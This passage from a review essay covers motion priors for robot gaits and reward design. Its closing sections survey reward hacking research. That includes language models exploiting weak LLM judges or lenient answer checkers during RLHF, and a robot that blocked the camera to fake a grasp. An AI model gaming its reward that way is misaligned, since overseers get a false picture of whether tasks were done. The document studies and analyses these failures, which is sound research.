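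The gains for AMP are large, which suggests that applying the same prior in every situation caused much of its harm to task performance. SMP, the reusable prior based on a diffusion model, gained less on four of the five tasks. Mo and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit also depends on how a prior turns recordings into guidance for the policy. But relevance may not explain the whole improvement. When the researchers shuffled the relevance weights, the policy learned dribbling more slowly but still reached a competitive return. They also did not measure movement quality directly, so we do not know whether raising the returns made the style worse.

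The same study shows how strongly AMP depends on the mix of clips. AMP's style reward is higher for movements that are more common in the recordings, so duplicating a clip changes the reward without adding information. When Mo and colleagues included every walking clip 100 times, AMP's return for reaching a target fell by 11.5%, from 408 to 361, compared with a fall of only 2.8% with learned relevance. The method cannot supply movements that are missing from the recordings.

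Priors without a discriminator can also favor one movement. Cheng and colleagues' prior corrects the robot's own recent motion, so it tends to reinforce whatever the robot already does. They measured the imbalance between forehands and backhands in tennis, where 0 means the robot plays both equally well and 1 means it plays only one. The imbalance was 0.73 when the correction kept most of the robot's movement and 0.24 when it kept little. Keeping most of it also left the movement furthest from the recordings. Keeping the least was slightly worse than a middle setting. The researchers had to tune the setting for each task.

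### Sliding feet and other flawed recordings

All these methods assume that the recordings show good movement for the body in question. But a robot's limbs and joints differ from a person's, and retargeting can introduce errors. A foot may slide when it should be still, float above the floor or sink into it, and one leg may pass through the other.

Foot sliding often comes from inconsistent scaling. Suppose a person takes 70-centimeter steps and the robot's legs are 20% shorter. If the program shrinks the leg movements to match but still moves the trunk 70 centimeters per step, the robot's step covers only 56 centimeters and its foot must slide the other 14. *Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the errors in two widely used programs to scaling. The paper's own program, GMR, scales different body parts separately but shrinks the body's travel by the same factor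 in every direction.

They converted 21 human motions for the Unitree G1 with GMR and the two other programs, PHC and ProtoMotions. They also used a version supplied by the robot's manufacturer. For each result, they trained a tracking policy with Liao and colleagues' method, without adjusting the reward to compensate for errors. On 14 of the 21 motions, the policies succeeded almost every time with all four versions. The table shows success rates in a second simulator for three of the others:

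| Motion | Main flaw | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long dance | PHC: body sinks into the floor | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop-and-go run | ProtoMotions: legs intersect | 74% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Another dance | GMR: waist angle jumps suddenly | 100% | 100% | 51% | 100% |

Retargeting errors are thus often harmless but can ruin particular motions. One of the worst put the body up to 60 centimeters below the floor. In a separate test, 20 people judged GMR's motions more faithful to the original than those of PHC or ProtoMotions.

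*PHUMA* (2025) reaches a somewhat different conclusion about which errors matter. It compared six retargeting methods by training tracking policies on the motions each method produced. Faithfulness to the original movement mattered most, while versions that differed mainly in sliding and floor penetration performed about equally well. The two findings are compatible if policies can correct small contact errors but not a missing or badly distorted movement.

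Both studies tested tracking, and a motion prior could react differently to the same flaws. If every recorded foot slides and no simulated foot can, an AMP discriminator can identify the recordings by the sliding alone. It may then give a natural step a low score because the foot doesn't slide. Peng and colleagues recognized that a body unlike the recorded one may not be able to reproduce the recorded transitions exactly, but they still found the discriminator useful for many movements. Testing AMP on the same clips with several levels of sliding would show how much it tolerates.

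A more thorough remedy is to retarget the motion inside a physics simulator, where bodies cannot pass through each other. *ReActor* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and avoids the self-intersections produced by the two methods it was compared with. Simulated physics can correct impossible contacts, but it does not ensure that the corrected movement is still what the performer intended.

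### Separating the causes

Changing one part of the training at a time shows where many of these failures come from. In AMP's heading task, the discriminator's design and the weights stayed the same while the clips changed, so the loss of speed with walking clips came from the data. The retargeting failures also came from the data, since cleaner versions of the same motions succeeded.

The held pose and the forward shuffle cannot come from how the task reward was weighted against the motion prior, because those policies had no task reward. Restoring velocities largely fixed the held pose, so the learned score was at fault. The shuffle came partly from the learned score and partly from a failure of search. Mode collapse usually has the same two causes, and an uneven mix of clips makes it worse.

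Wen and colleagues kept the flat-ground recordings and changed only the relative weights of style and task, which was enough to turn failure into success on stairs and stepping stones. The original weights caused the failure only because the recordings did not fit the terrain. A high style weight might have done no harm with recordings of people climbing stairs.

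## Do natural gaits serve real robots better?

A motion prior is easier to justify if natural movement also makes a robot safer, cheaper to run or more welcome among people. Feng and colleagues argue that a mechanical gait can look intimidating, make annoying noise and wear out parts of the feet sooner. Taylor, Bashkirov and colleagues (2021) say in *Learning Bipedal Robot Locomotion from Human Movement* that people expect a human-shaped robot to move like a human. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior* that most humanoid controllers produce stiff, bent-legged gaits, which they think will make it harder for robots to enter households.

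Skeptics argue that the best gait for a robot may look strange to us because its body differs from ours. When a person walks, tendons at the ankle stretch and spring back, which supplies part of the push into the next step. Most humanoid robots have no such springs, so their motors have to do all the work. A motion prior scores how the body moves, not how hard the motors work. As Choi and colleagues point out, a robot can therefore move like a person while its motors use energy quite differently from human joints.

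### Why flailing and jitter fail on hardware

Both sides agree that the worst gaits, such as flailing and trembling, often depend on things that are possible only in a simulator.

The first obstacle is the motor. A simulated motor may reach a new torque instantly and never get hot, but a real one takes time to respond, and the heat in its windings grows roughly with the square of the torque. If the motor can't keep up with the commands, the body ends up in positions that the policy was not trained on.

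Delay also affects fast movements much more than slow ones. If a correction takes effect 20 milliseconds late, the delay hardly matters for a stride that repeats once a second, because it is only 2% of the cycle. But it is half a cycle for a joint trembling 25 times a second, so a push meant to bring the joint back drives it further away.

Gears add backlash, a small gap between the teeth in which the motor turns but the joint doesn't. A trembling joint can cross this gap dozens of times a second, and the teeth knock together each time. Taylor and colleagues included up to 5 degrees of backlash in their simulator, and the policy learned to aim slightly past each target to make up for it. They also had the policy command joint speeds, which the program added up into joint angles, so a sudden jump in the command changed the angle only gradually. On their 30-centimeter-tall robot, this reduced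 motor jitter until they could no longer see it.

The last obstacle is error in the simulated physics. Simulators use simplified formulas for friction and contact, and a policy can learn to exploit their flaws to get thrust, for example by vibrating its feet against the ground. A common precaution is domain randomization, which changes the physics between training episodes so that a trick that works at only one value of friction earns little reward on average. Taylor and colleagues varied the friction and softness of the ground as well as the backlash.

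These obstacles rule out violent gaits, but they do not favor human or animal gaits over other smooth ones.

### An early test on a robot dog

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, were among the first to take AMP from animation to a real robot, the four-legged Unitree A1. They compared three rewards. The first was only for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. The second added 13 hand-designed terms, most of them penalties for unwanted behavior such as hard contacts and abrupt actions. The third combined the task reward, weighted 0.35, with a style reward, weighted 0.65. The style reward was based on only 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning.

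The researchers measured the cost of transport, which is the energy used per meter divided by the robot's weight. At a cost of 1, moving the robot one meter takes as much energy as lifting it one meter. The table shows results from simulation:

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Cost, task only | Cost, hand-designed terms | Cost, AMP | Actual speed, task only | Actual speed, AMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
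| 0.4 | 14.03 | 1.54 | 1.07 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 8.00 | 1.37 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 1.2 | 6.05 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 1.6 | 5.18 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.61 | 1.52 |

The task-only policy moved by vibrating its legs at high speed. It used 5 to 13 times as much energy as the AMP policy, but it was better at what it had been trained to do, matching the commanded speed more closely at all four speeds.

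Escontrela and colleagues considered this gait too violent to try on the robot. It is reasonable to expect that it would have failed on hardware, but nobody tested this. The AMP policy did transfer to the real A1, which followed changing commands and navigated a course with sharp turns. The robot paced at 1 meter per second and switched to a canter, with all four feet briefly off the ground, when the commanded speed rose to 2 meters per second.

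The comparison with the hand-designed reward is better evidence about natural movement, since both policies avoided violent vibration. The AMP policy used 21% to 32% less energy. The researchers suggest that evolution made dogs' gaits efficient and that the policy picked up some of this efficiency from the recordings. They may be right, but the hand-designed reward was a weak baseline for energy use, because its only direct penalty on effort was a tiny one on torque. Fu and colleagues had already obtained efficient gaits on the same model of robot with a strong energy penalty and no recordings. A comparison with that reward would have shown whether the dog recordings contributed anything beyond energy efficiency.

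### Humanoids with and without human data

Two studies from 2026 compare humanoid policies with and without human data more directly. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for Boston Dynamics' Atlas R1 using about three hours of recorded human walking, running, turning and sidestepping. A first policy learned to track the recordings, and a second learned to produce the same movements from speed commands alone. Further training alternated between following new commands and tracking the recordings. The comparison policy used the same sensors and randomized physics but no human data.

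In simulation, the two policies followed most commands about equally well and withstood similar pushes. The policy trained with human data was less accurate at commands that were rare in the recordings, such as fast diagonal walking. It was more accurate at very low speeds, probably because the recordings included slow shuffling. It also took longer to reach high speeds, since people accelerate gradually. On the real Atlas, it rolled from heel to toe and stepped more quietly, although the researchers did not measure the noise. Atlas had done much the same in the ZEST experiments.

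Human data seems to do little harm when a robot has to follow commands and stay upright, but this study provides no evidence that it helps much either. The policy without human data was good enough to run on the robot. The researchers did not compare energy use. For the policy with human data, they reported that at a commanded 2 meters per second, the error in steady speed was 0.13 in simulation and 0.20 on the robot.

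Choi and colleagues did measure energy on a real Unitree G1. They trained policies with and without a prior learned from human walking, and with and without their temporary tilt in gravity. The table gives the cost of transport on the robot:

| Direction | Ordinary training | Ordinary training with prior | Tilted gravity | Tilted gravity with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.581 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.436 |
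| Backward | 0.614 | 0.499 | 0.622 | 0.499 |
| Sideways | 0.587 | 0.489 | 0.585 | 0.406 |

The policy with the prior used less energy in all six comparisons, by 10% to 31%. With the prior, the robot also stood more upright and swung its arms more naturally, while under both policies without it, the robot walked with bent knees.

These savings are less certain than they look. Each number comes from one trained policy and two to six short walks. The researchers estimated distance from the robot's joint angles and motion sensors, a method that recovered 91% to 100% of the true distance in simulation. An error of that size could account for much of the smallest saving, though not the largest.

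Their simulations support a smaller benefit. With ordinary training, the prior reduced the energy used to walk forward by about 12% when comparing only walks at similar speeds. But the robot also followed commands less reliably. It failed to make progress in 16% of attempts, compared with almost none without the prior, and its average speed error more than doubled. Adding the tilted gravity during training reduced the failures to about 5%.

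The motors' work shows how walking more like a person saved the robot energy, even though it had no tendons and its motors could not divide the work as human joints do. With ordinary training, the prior cut the knees' share of the positive work done by the main leg joints from 31% to 17%, close to the human share. The ankles' share doubled, but only to 11%, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The hips did most of the rest.

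Straight knees probably save more energy than these figures show. A motor that holds a bent knee still under the body's weight does no mechanical work, but it draws current and heats up. Measurements of mechanical work don't include this energy.

A robot can also learn to straighten its knees without human data. BRUCE did so under an energy limit set by Huang and colleagues, and the real robot's motors used about a sixth as much energy as with a conventional planning controller. Some gaits are therefore both natural and energy-efficient, but neither study compared a motion prior with an energy limit on the same robot.

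### When the cheaper gait looks odd

The gait that looks natural is not always the most efficient for a robot. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four fixed gaits, including trotting and pronking (bouncing off all four feet at once). Gazelles pronk, but dogs and horses do not normally travel this way. At 0.5 meters per second, pronking had a cost of transport of 1.49, against 1.09 for trotting. At 2 meters per second, pronking had the lower cost of transport, 1.08 against 1.16, so a robot limited to a doglike trot would use about 7% more energy at that speed.

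A humanoid on inline skates went further from ordinary walking. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) reports an energy cost of 0.326 for skating and 0.665 for walking, in simulation at 1 meter per second. The robot pushed mainly with one leg and struggled to turn on the spot. Most of the saving presumably came from the wheels, and pushing equally with both legs might have used even less energy. But the result shows that a lopsided gait can be efficient.

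### A robot with an oversized head

Some robots have bodies that no human motion recording fits. Cosmo, built to look like a film character, weighs 25 kilograms. Its head weighs 4 kilograms, or 16% of the total, roughly twice the share in a person. Wide shells around the body also restrict its joints. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) compared Cosmo with a conventional humanoid, ARTEMIS, by moving the same joints on both in simulation. Cosmo's center of mass shifted by up to 30 millimeters and that of ARTEMIS by 6.

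The team used AMP and human recordings to teach Cosmo to walk with a swagger, but the recordings alone were not enough for safe walking. They covered only a few fixed speeds and did not show how Cosmo's own body responds. The researchers therefore added recordings of Cosmo walking under a conventional controller. Without these, the robot took rapid, ineffective steps and barely lifted its feet. When the researchers kept these recordings but left out a standing pose, the robot nearly jumped as it started to walk.

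They also had to reward safe foot placement. Without reward terms for foot height and stumbling, the feet hit the ground hard enough to endanger the hardware. Raising the weight on style from 0.4 to 0.9 brought the movement closer to the recordings but lowered the safety score from 0.720 to 0.679. The scores varied by about 0.11, so this trade-off is tentative.

The final policy worked on the real robot. Cosmo walked slowly, with swinging shoulders and slight head movements, and kept its joint torques within 20 newton-meters. Flores Alvarez and colleagues showed that a robot with a very unhuman body can move in a natural style if some of the recordings come from that body. They did not test whether a less natural gait would have been steadier, but steadiness was only part of the goal for a robot meant to entertain.

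### Three ways to swing the arms

Arm swing is a good test of the dispute because a robot can walk without it. In *Human-like arm swing strategies in ES–SAC humanoid gait*, Ayyıldız and Polat (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with three motors in each leg and one at each shoulder. In one version, each arm swung forward with the opposite leg, as in people; in another, with the leg on the same side; and in the third, the arms were locked. They trained each version five times on flat ground, then tested the policies on flat and uneven ground.

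| Ground | Arm pattern | Speed (m/s) | Average sideways drift (m) | Mechanical energy per meter (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Opposite leg | 1.54 | 0.22 | 546 |
| Flat | Same leg | 1.62 | 0.23 | 557 |
| Flat | Locked | 1.01 | 0.18 | 534 |
| Uneven | Opposite leg | 1.59 | 0.45 | 482 |
| Uneven | Same leg | 1.66 | 0.28 | 554 |
| Uneven | Locked | 1.06 | 0.33 | 491 |

The human pattern used 2% less energy on flat ground and 13% less on uneven ground than the unnatural pattern, in which each arm swings with the leg on the same side. The unnatural pattern was 4% to 5% faster and needed 7% to 10% less torque for its speed. It also drifted less from its path on uneven ground, although according to the paper's abstract the human pattern tracked better there. The results on uneven ground varied too much for either the energy saving or the difference in drift there to be reliable.

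Robots that swung their arms in either pattern walked much faster than robots with locked arms, but the reward may explain part of the difference. To encourage the chosen pattern, the reward multiplied each shoulder's angle by a hip's angle, so larger leg swings also earned more. The robots with locked arms had no such incentive to swing their legs farther.

The effect on energy was smaller in the simulation than in people. Ayyıldız and Polat cite human experiments in which walking with the arms held still raised energy use by about 12%, and swinging each arm with the leg on the same side raised it by up to 26%. Those experiments measured the energy the body consumes, while the simulation counted only mechanical work at the joints, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The reward also prescribed each pattern, so the study does not show which one a robot would adopt to save energy.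 The researchers did not test any of the three patterns on hardware.

### What people see

If people are to live and work with robots, their opinion of a gait matters in its own right, but few researchers have asked for it. *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), which is about robot handwriting, notes that researchers use human judgments to evaluate robot motion much less often than they use objective measures. It adds that viewers respond to changes in a movement's speed and force as well as to its path, and that their responses vary considerably from person to person.

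The most relevant rating study used a simulated robot dog about the size of a toy poodle. Hafner, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies*, gave it a spine with four joints and wrote four spine controllers. Fifty people watched videos of the robot walking, trotting and turning, and rated its movement as more natural with two of the controllers than with a rigid spine. None of the four controllers saved energy, including the two rated more natural.

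One of the controllers copied spine movements from a real walking dog, and it was not one of the two that viewers preferred. A movement taken from an animal may not look natural on a robot with a different body. The study used conventional controllers and did not test reinforcement learning, but its result suggests that measuring how closely a gait matches recordings is not a substitute for asking people how natural it looks.

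Pose error does not consistently match observers' ratings. It agreed with them fairly well in Liu, Qi and colleagues' tests of motion trackers, but barely better than chance in Zhao and colleagues' tests of computer-generated movement. The trackers also had the same clip to follow, and pose error is harder to use for comparing two walking policies that were never given one.

The hardware studies of natural walking mostly don't ask observers for their opinions. Because style is subjective, Zhang and colleagues used distance from the recordings as a proxy for it, while Choi and colleagues described the gaits from their own observations. Neither group asked outside observers which robot they would rather share a corridor with.

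### A fair comparison on one robot

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to compare natural gaits with the best available task-driven gaits on the same robot. A policy that vibrates its feet is too easy to beat. The comparison should include at least three kinds of policy:

- one trained to follow commands, with realistic motor limits, delay and backlash in the simulator;
- one that also has a limit on energy use;
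- one with the same energy limit and a motion prior.

Each would need several training runs, because a single run may find a good or bad gait by chance. All the policies should walk at the same measured speeds, on flat and uneven ground, and the researchers should measure the energy drawn from the battery, which includes heat as well as mechanical work.

Measuring falls and wear requires much longer tests than researchers usually run. Choi and colleagues' hardware measurements covered 258 meters of walking in total. A robot that falls once per kilometer on average would have about a 77% chance of walking that far without falling. Distinguishing a rate of one fall per kilometer from a rate of two would take many kilometers of walking per policy. To measure wear, researchers could run each gait for hundreds of hours on matched robots and compare gear backlash and foot damage before and after.

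People who do not know how the robots were trained could rate their gaits in person and on video. They should answer separate questions about whether the robot moves naturally, whether they can predict its next step and whether they feel comfortable near it, because a gait might do well on one and badly on another.

Comparing the second and third policies would be the most informative. If they used the same energy, fell equally often and wore out parts at the same rate, the remaining reason to use human recordings would be how people react to the robot. If the policy with the prior fell less often or wore out parts more slowly, the recordings would be adding something useful that an energy limit does not.

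## What the case shows about objectives that leave the intended behavior open

A reward for forward speed doesn't specify how the body should move, so the gait depends on chance, the body's mechanics and whatever adds a little speed. The same problem can arise in any task where a designer scores an outcome but also cares how it is achieved. For example, a company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings probably also wants the answers to be true.

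### Ties and reversals

A reward can leave the intended behavior open by ranking two behaviors equally when the designer prefers one of them. It can also rank the worse behavior higher. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this distinction precise. They compare a proxy reward, which the program computes, with the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

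J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average return. A tie under the proxy does not meet this definition, but a reversal does.

One example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom gives the robot no reason to clean the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse job above a better one. A reward for cleaning the attic alone can, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out of the reward if together they matter no more than the least important thing it includes.

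A reward for speed fails this test because it scores a runner with flailing arms higher for being a tenth of a meter per second faster, although most viewers care more about the flailing than the extra speed.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues also proved that harmless ties are rare. If training can choose among all policies, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all can avoid every reversal only if it ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does. For example, suppose a runner with quiet arms and a runner with windmilling arms tie on speed. If the quiet runner slows very slightly, the windmilling runner scores higher on the proxy, even though the designer still prefers the quiet one. A small change like this can turn any tie that matters to the designer into a reversal.

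The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and it counts reversals that might never occur in training. The researchers stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. They conclude that designers must limit either the set of possible policies or the optimization. A realistic body partly limits the policies, but it still allows infinitely many gaits.

Weak optimization can also hide a reversal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues cite an experiment with Half-Cheetah, a standard two-legged running body, in which the policy learned to cartwheel. The cartwheeling policy earned so much more reward than earlier policies that it broke the simulator. Cartwheeling would always have earned more reward, but earlier training had not found it.

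The fault may also lie outside the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from bugs or missing constraints in the environment, such as the misplaced heel contact that the simulated sprinter exploited. A designer would fix a flawed reward by changing it, but would have to repair the simulator to fix the heel contact. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together.

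### Many rewards for one behavior

Because writing a complete reward is so hard, a designer might try to infer one from recordings of good behavior, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) found that a key difficulty is the large number of rewards that fit the same recordings. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere fits any recording, because it makes every behavior optimal.

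More data does not necessarily identify a single reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain possible even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, a designer can give each state s any number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel, except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

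The ambiguity matters when rewards that fit the same data lead to different behavior where the designer wants to use them. A recording of someone walking on flat ground might fit both a reward for saving energy and a reward for keeping the head steady. On stairs, those two rewards could favor different movements.

A motion prior avoids this problem by directly scoring how closely a movement resembles the recorded one, without inferring why the person moved that way. This helps explain why a few seconds of recordings can teach a gait but are a poor guide on unfamiliar terrain.

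### What a prior can and cannot outweigh

A simplified calculation shows when a reference for good behavior prevails over the task reward. Suppose a policy chooses among several gaits. Let qᵢ be the probability of gait i under the reference, rᵢ its reward, and pᵢ its probability under the new policy. Training maximizes

Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. It is zero if the two are the same. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away.

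The probabilities must add up to 1, so we subtract λ(Σ pᵢ − 1), where λ is a constant that enforces this, and set the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero:

rᵢ − β log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − β − λ = 0

Solving for pᵢ shows that it is proportional to qᵢ exp(rᵢ/β). For two gaits, this means

p_flail / p_natural = (q_flail / q_natural) × exp((r_flail − r_natural)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a belief update, in which the reference is the prior belief about what to do and the reward acts as evidence.

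Suppose β is 0.1, and the reference gives a natural gait a probability of 0.9 and a flailing one 0.001, so the natural gait starts out 900 times as likely. The table shows how a reward advantage for flailing changes that ratio. The last column counts only these two gaits.

| Reward advantage of flailing | Factor exp(advantage/0.1) | Flailing's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 0.2% |
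| 0.5 | 148 | 14% |
| 0.68 | 898 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 22,026 | 96% |

With a reward advantage of 0.05, flailing remains very unlikely, but with an advantage of 1.0 it becomes the usual choice. The prior therefore determines the gait when rewards are equal or nearly equal, but a large difference in reward outweighs it.

Whether an advantage in reward counts as large depends on β. If β were 0.005, an advantage of only 0.05 would give flailing its 96% share. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the reference.

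When two behaviors earn the same reward, the penalty keeps them in their original proportions. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) tests this with 100 possible actions, half of which earn the same reward and fall into two separate groups. Ordinary reinforcement learning kept using both groups at every penalty weight above zero. Motion priors likewise reduce task reward very little when many gaits do the task equally well.

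AMP differs from this calculation because it limits the penalty for departing from its reference. Under the formula, a gait with a reference probability of zero can never appear, however much reward it earns. In Peng and colleagues' design of AMP, a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for such a gait.

### Penalizing unfamiliar states

The calculation does not show that staying near a reference serves the designer's real goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives conditions under which staying near one does serve that goal.

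A designer usually has some ordinary behavior in mind and picks a proxy, a score that correlates with success at that behavior. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars shared a highway with human drivers. The goal was short commutes, and the proxy was average speed, which correlates with short commutes in normal traffic. After training on the proxy alone, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

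Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp forever, so the proxy's failure in that case did not show up in ordinary driving. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the trained policy with a base policy, such as a model of human driving, and call the result reward hacking if the trained policy does worse on the true reward.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the improvement in true reward:

G_true ≥ (G_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

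G_true and G_proxy are the improvements in true and proxy reward over the base policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The correlation r measures how closely the proxy follows the true reward in the states and actions that the base policy visits. The divergence χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions.

Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the minimum change is −0.25, so the policy may have become worse. The same gain in the proxy is less trustworthy when the policy moves further from familiar behavior to get it.

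The theorem concerns the states a policy visits as well as its actions because small changes in action can accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A walking robot could change each ankle command only a little and reach a very different posture. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalizing only differences in action cannot, in general, guarantee a minimum for the true reward.

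The χ² divergence is also much more sensitive to unfamiliar behavior than the KL divergence. If a state is 1,000 times as common under the new policy as under the old one, each visit adds about 1,000 to χ² but only about 7 to KL.

They tested the idea on five tasks. Besides traffic and diabetes, these were setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, watering tomatoes in a small grid world, and training a chatbot. The tomato proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

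| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, the trained policy did worse than the base policy on every task. The action penalty prevented this but barely changed the results for the pandemic and diabetes tasks, while the state penalty improved results on all five tasks. The chatbot wrote a single reply to each prompt, so the state and action penalties were equivalent for that task.

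These results use the weight for each penalty that gave the highest true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward would not need a proxy. The theorem suggests a weight, but it depends on r, which designers usually don't know because they can't measure the true reward.

Like AMP, the method of Laidlaw and colleagues adjusts the reward with a discriminator. AMP also scores the states the body passes through, so small changes in the motor commands cannot add up to a strange posture without affecting the score.

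But the theorem gives AMP no guarantee. The theorem's χ² divergence becomes infinite if the policy does something the base policy never does, whereas AMP's loss corresponds to a milder χ² divergence that is always finite. The base policies of Laidlaw and colleagues also acted in the same environment as the trained ones, while AMP's recordings usually come from a person with a different body. This difference may justify limiting AMP's penalty, since an unlimited one could punish a robot severely for movements it cannot avoid. The theorem also requires the task reward to correlate with what the designer wants across the recorded movements, and Peng and colleagues did not measure that correlation.

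### Asking people which clip is better

A designer who has no recordings can still recognize good behavior. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgments to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned a reward function that predicted these choices, and the policy trained on that reward while new comparisons came in.

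The network assumes that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the person should prefer clip 1 about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the actual choices. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

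Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers used 800 comparisons to teach Half-Cheetah to move forward while standing on one leg. This resembles the gait problem, because a reward for moving forward does not specify how many legs to use. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and only had to recognize a backflip, whereas DeepMimic needed a recording of one.

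Comparisons of short clips can miss the structure of a longer movement. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught Hopper double backflips from 300 comparisons, using a learned reward that depends on earlier moments. A reward that scored each moment separately failed because it had no record of earlier rotations. A similar weakness sometimes led DeepMimic to learn a backward hop instead of a backflip.

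People can also judge only what they see. The standard rewards for these simulated robots penalize large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because torque is not visible in a video. A gait trained on comparisons alone could therefore look good and still overheat the motors. Skalse, Howe and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead earned the learned reward by positioning itself between the object and the camera.

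The comparisons also have to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the learned reward failed in the same way as reused discriminators, capturing only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score, so the same volley repeated endlessly.

### The reference penalty in language models

Chatbot developers often combine both sources of information. They train a reward model on human comparisons of responses, then train the chatbot with reinforcement learning to score higher on it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, often the same chatbot before this stage of training. The KL penalty applies to every token, or piece of a word, and grows when the new model assigns its chosen token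 a higher probability than the reference model did.

The reference model plays much the same role as recorded movement. It already produces fluent text, so the reward model does not have to specify fluency completely. It is also easier to use because it can give a probability for any text. AMP needs a discriminator because a collection of motion clips cannot give a probability for a new movement.

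The evidence on whether this penalty prevents reward hacking is mixed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says it can help significantly but restricts what the model can learn. The chatbot results of Laidlaw and colleagues support the claim that it helps, since without a penalty the true reward fell far below the base policy's. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that reward hacking worsens as a model drifts from the responses used to train the reward model, which is a good reason to limit the drift.

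*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found no such benefit. It trained a language model to score well with another model that judged responses without reasoning first, using penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at all four weights and with no penalty. One possible explanation, based on the formula above, is that the gain from scoring well with the weaker judge was too large for these penalties to offset. Larger weights might have worked, but they would also have left the model less room to improve.

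The penalty can even do harm if the reference behaves worse than the model would after training without a penalty. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied tasks with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. In one setting, training without a penalty reduced the share of accepted answers that exploited the checker. A penalty weight of 0.3 canceled this improvement, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. In another setting, training without a penalty drove accuracy from 0.926 to zero, so staying close to the original model would have been much better.

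Some developers now leave the penalty out, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Others add the missing information in a different form. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read responses during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor. Another model then applied the penalties to every response.

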